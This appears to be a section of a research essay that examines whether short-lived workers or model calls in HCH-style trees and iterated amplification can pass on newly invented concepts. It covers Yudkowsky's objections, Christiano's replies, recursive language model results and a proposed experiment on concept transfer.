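### Can workers use a concept that takes longer to learn than they have?

These calculations assume that a node can learn a concept from its message at all. Christiano's case for HCH is that people with only a short time each will eventually reach good enough answers if enough of them can consult each other. He also hopes to keep the system safe by starting with workers that don't pursue harmful goals and combining them without introducing such goals.

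Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, imagines workers who live for one day, start with only arithmetic, and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He doubts that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. Second derivatives can be explained by comparison with acceleration, but he sees no comparison that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design, let alone invent it.

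He grants that such workers could carry out the steps of a computation they don't understand, but then a larger program is doing the thinking. If no worker understands what the program is designing, none can tell whether the design is harmful, and their good intentions offer little protection.

One commenter on the post accepted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably replace one scientist working for a year. They doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors". In a week, a scientist might spend a day or two catching up on what others have found and still have time to add to it, while ten minutes isn't enough even to catch up.

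A reply that appears to be Christiano's argues that the knowledge can be divided too. If a theory has two conditions, a different person can be responsible for each, and a third can work with the theory without holding both in mind. The reply also calls calculus a poor example for the objection, because anything people can formalise can be distributed this way, and intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster.

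Another commenter objected that some work involves too much connected information to pass on. A scientist might need a whole week to absorb the state of a project, then be replaced by another who has to start over. A chess search is easy to divide if the branches are independent, but harder if what one worker learns in one branch should change how others search theirs. The reply was that a worker can always repeat the other branch's work. In the 121-node tree, that could mean rerunning a 40-node subtree to recover an idea that would fit in one message.

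A model can read 800 tokens almost at once, so the message budget matters more than time. A node that uses 80% of its budget on definitions is in much the same position as the scientist who spends all week catching up. The objection is much weaker with a budget of 10,000 tokens.

Models learn far more than arithmetic in training, including calculus, so their messages need to explain only what is new. When a text is in the prompt, they often draw inferences that they miss after fine-tuning on the same text. Goedel-Architect already proves lemmas in separate calls, though in standard mathematics.

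The formalisation argument seems right in principle but gives little idea of how much work formalising takes. The agents in AutoformBench needed long runs with a compiler to build a theory around formal definitions, and nobody knows how much of that work could still be done if it were split into short calls.

The reply that seems to be Christiano's also concedes that a person's skill may exist only in what their brain learned through practice, with no explicit method they could write down. A tree can't access such a skill through short messages and has to learn it again from scratch. The corresponding case for a model is a concept it can use well only after fine-tuning.

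### Workers that can read only a few words

Christiano has also proposed a much stricter "low-bandwidth" tree to limit the damage from harmful inputs. A misleading argument could corrupt one worker, which might then pass it on to others. In this tree, each worker can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, though it can pass on longer texts unread. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not.

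A set of 10⁸ inputs is large enough to cover any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about ten words of ordinary English, because ordinary English is more predictable. At ten words each, at least 60 workers would have to share the 600 words of definitions, and none could read even the whole definition of "glenic". One worker might compare 5 with 4, another 5 with 6, and a third combine the results.

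Christiano tried this kind of reasoning with pictures. Two players argue about what a picture shows. Each must support a claim such as "it's a cat" with simpler claims about ears, then lines, and eventually a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He concluded that the honest player could win quite easily. Something similar might work for a definition, but each use of the definition would need its own small tree.

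The benchmark results in earlier sections don't apply to such workers, because the models in those tests read the whole definition. A list of 10⁸ prepared answers could replace each worker. Any grasp of the new concept would then have to come from how the workers are connected, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

### Experiments with short-lived human workers

Christiano responded to Yudkowsky by proposing to run the experiment, and Ought set out to run it with people. Ought later moved from factored cognition to factored evaluation, in which workers judge an answer instead of producing one. A judge may need to understand less of a new concept, since checking one step of a proof about glenic lists requires only the part of the definition that the step uses.

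People also differ from model calls in that they remember what they have read, so someone who has worked on one part of a problem can't start the next part fresh. Experiments with people can show whether a problem can be divided, but not how well a model uses a definition given only in the prompt.

Progress has been slower than the optimists expected. Under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter saw a good chance that people could learn to divide tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and hoped for good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked about these demonstrations two years later, the answer was "I think not". Work on some easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than hoped. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's side, at least for people.

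### Iterated amplification

Christiano's *iterated amplification* uses delegation to train a model. It alternates two steps:

1. Amplification: a person answers questions with the help of many copies of the current model.
2. Distillation: training produces a new model that gives the same answers by itself, and this model becomes the helper in the next round.

In the first round, every message that uses the word "glenic" includes its definition. If the training questions then use the word without the definition, the new model has to learn what it means, much as in context distillation. Later messages can then use "glenic" alone, which frees the 800 tokens for something else. However, if every training question includes the definition, the model may only get better at reading such definitions, without storing the concept in its weights.

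Each trained copy also replaces a whole subtree. A person who consults three copies sends 3 × 800 = 2,400 tokens of definitions, compared with 96,000 in the full tree.

Distilling a concept that only one problem needs would waste compute. By the earlier estimate, the method in *New News* uses at least as much compute as processing 2.66 million tokens, which is about what it takes to resend the definitions in 28 full trees. Distillation also copies mistakes. If the whole tree misunderstood "glenic", the trained model will too, and later messages will no longer contain a definition that might reveal the error.

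Iterated amplification partly answers the objection that every worker has to learn from scratch. Once some workers have arrived at a useful concept, distillation can pass it on to all later ones. But distillation only trains the model to match what the amplified system can do. If Yudkowsky is right that no arrangement of such workers would ever arrive at the concept, distillation can't teach it.

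### Recursive language models and sub-agents

Some recent systems already work much like these trees. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The top-level model receives only basic information, such as the prompt's length and opening words, and writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a model on each. A system like this could also store a definition as a variable and paste it word for word into every call.

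The researchers varied how many levels of calls the system could make. OOLONG asks questions about a long list that require labelling nearly every entry, and OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries:

| Levels of calls below the top | GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 32.0 |

GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the lower calls, improved with each added level, while Qwen3-Coder did worse in the deeper trees. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors in its code, and these spread to the calls below. The tests are small, with 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs and 50 in OOLONG, but the contrast fits the calculation above, in which a deeper tree helps only if its calls are reliable enough.

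How the model splits a problem also matters. On the mathematics part of a long-reasoning test, GPT-5.2 scored 26.0% by itself and 5.6% as a recursive model. The recursive model reached 32.0% when it was given hints about how to divide the problems. A node that invents a concept has to divide its problem without such hints.

Delegation may work well partly because the smaller questions are familiar. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained recursive models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The recursive models generalised better than the same model reading everything in one prompt. On OOLONG, the lower calls labelled short pieces of text about as accurately in the new tasks as in the training tasks. The researchers attribute this to each call still receiving a familiar kind of input, even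 when the whole task is new.

A newly invented concept would reduce accuracy, because every node that uses it gets an unfamiliar question. That study doesn't show by how much, because its tasks don't include any such concepts.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* why it can help to hide the rest of the problem from a model call. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, one call doubles 2 to get 4, another squares 4 to get 16 and returns 6, and the parent adds 1 to get 7. Each call sees only its own step. A model that sees all the steps may learn a shortcut, such as copying a nearby number that often happened to equal the answer in training.

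With enough training data, the model that saw everything did as well as the recursive model on problems like those in training. On longer problems, it failed while the recursive model remained accurate. Isolating a node helps only if the message it receives contains everything the answer depends on. The models could learn the meaning of "double" during training, but a node asked for 6 ◇ 2 also needs the rule a ◇ b = 3a − b. If its parent leaves the rule out, the isolated node can't solve the problem.

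### An experiment that would isolate the transfer

Nobody seems to have published a test that measures how much is lost when one model call passes a new concept to another. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), one model restates a mathematics problem and explains how to solve it without revealing the answer, and a second model has to solve it from that message alone. An experimenter could use the same setup with concepts that a program generates, so that neither model's training data contains them.

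The receiving model would answer the same questions under several conditions:

| What the receiver gets | What the result helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Only the concept's name | Whether it can answer without the definition |
| The same problem without the new concept | How hard the problem is in itself |
| All of the sender's working | How well it does with nothing left out |
| The original definition | How well it uses an in-context definition |
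| A definition the sender wrote | How much the sender's wording loses |
| The sender's definition with examples, lemmas or obligations | How much each addition helps |
| A definition that two or four other calls have reworded | How much is lost at each level of a tree |

Messages should be padded to the same length with irrelevant text where possible, so that a more informative message doesn't look worse just because it is longer.

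A model would need to answer roughly 3,000 test questions without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 0.1%, because a model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of doing the same. Fifty questions are too few to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%, yet a tree of 121 nodes has a 30% chance of avoiding any mistake at 99% and an 89% chance at 99.9%. The experimenter should also put each question to the receiver several times. If the receiver keeps getting the same questions wrong, its errors are correlated, and voting will help less than the simple calculation suggests.
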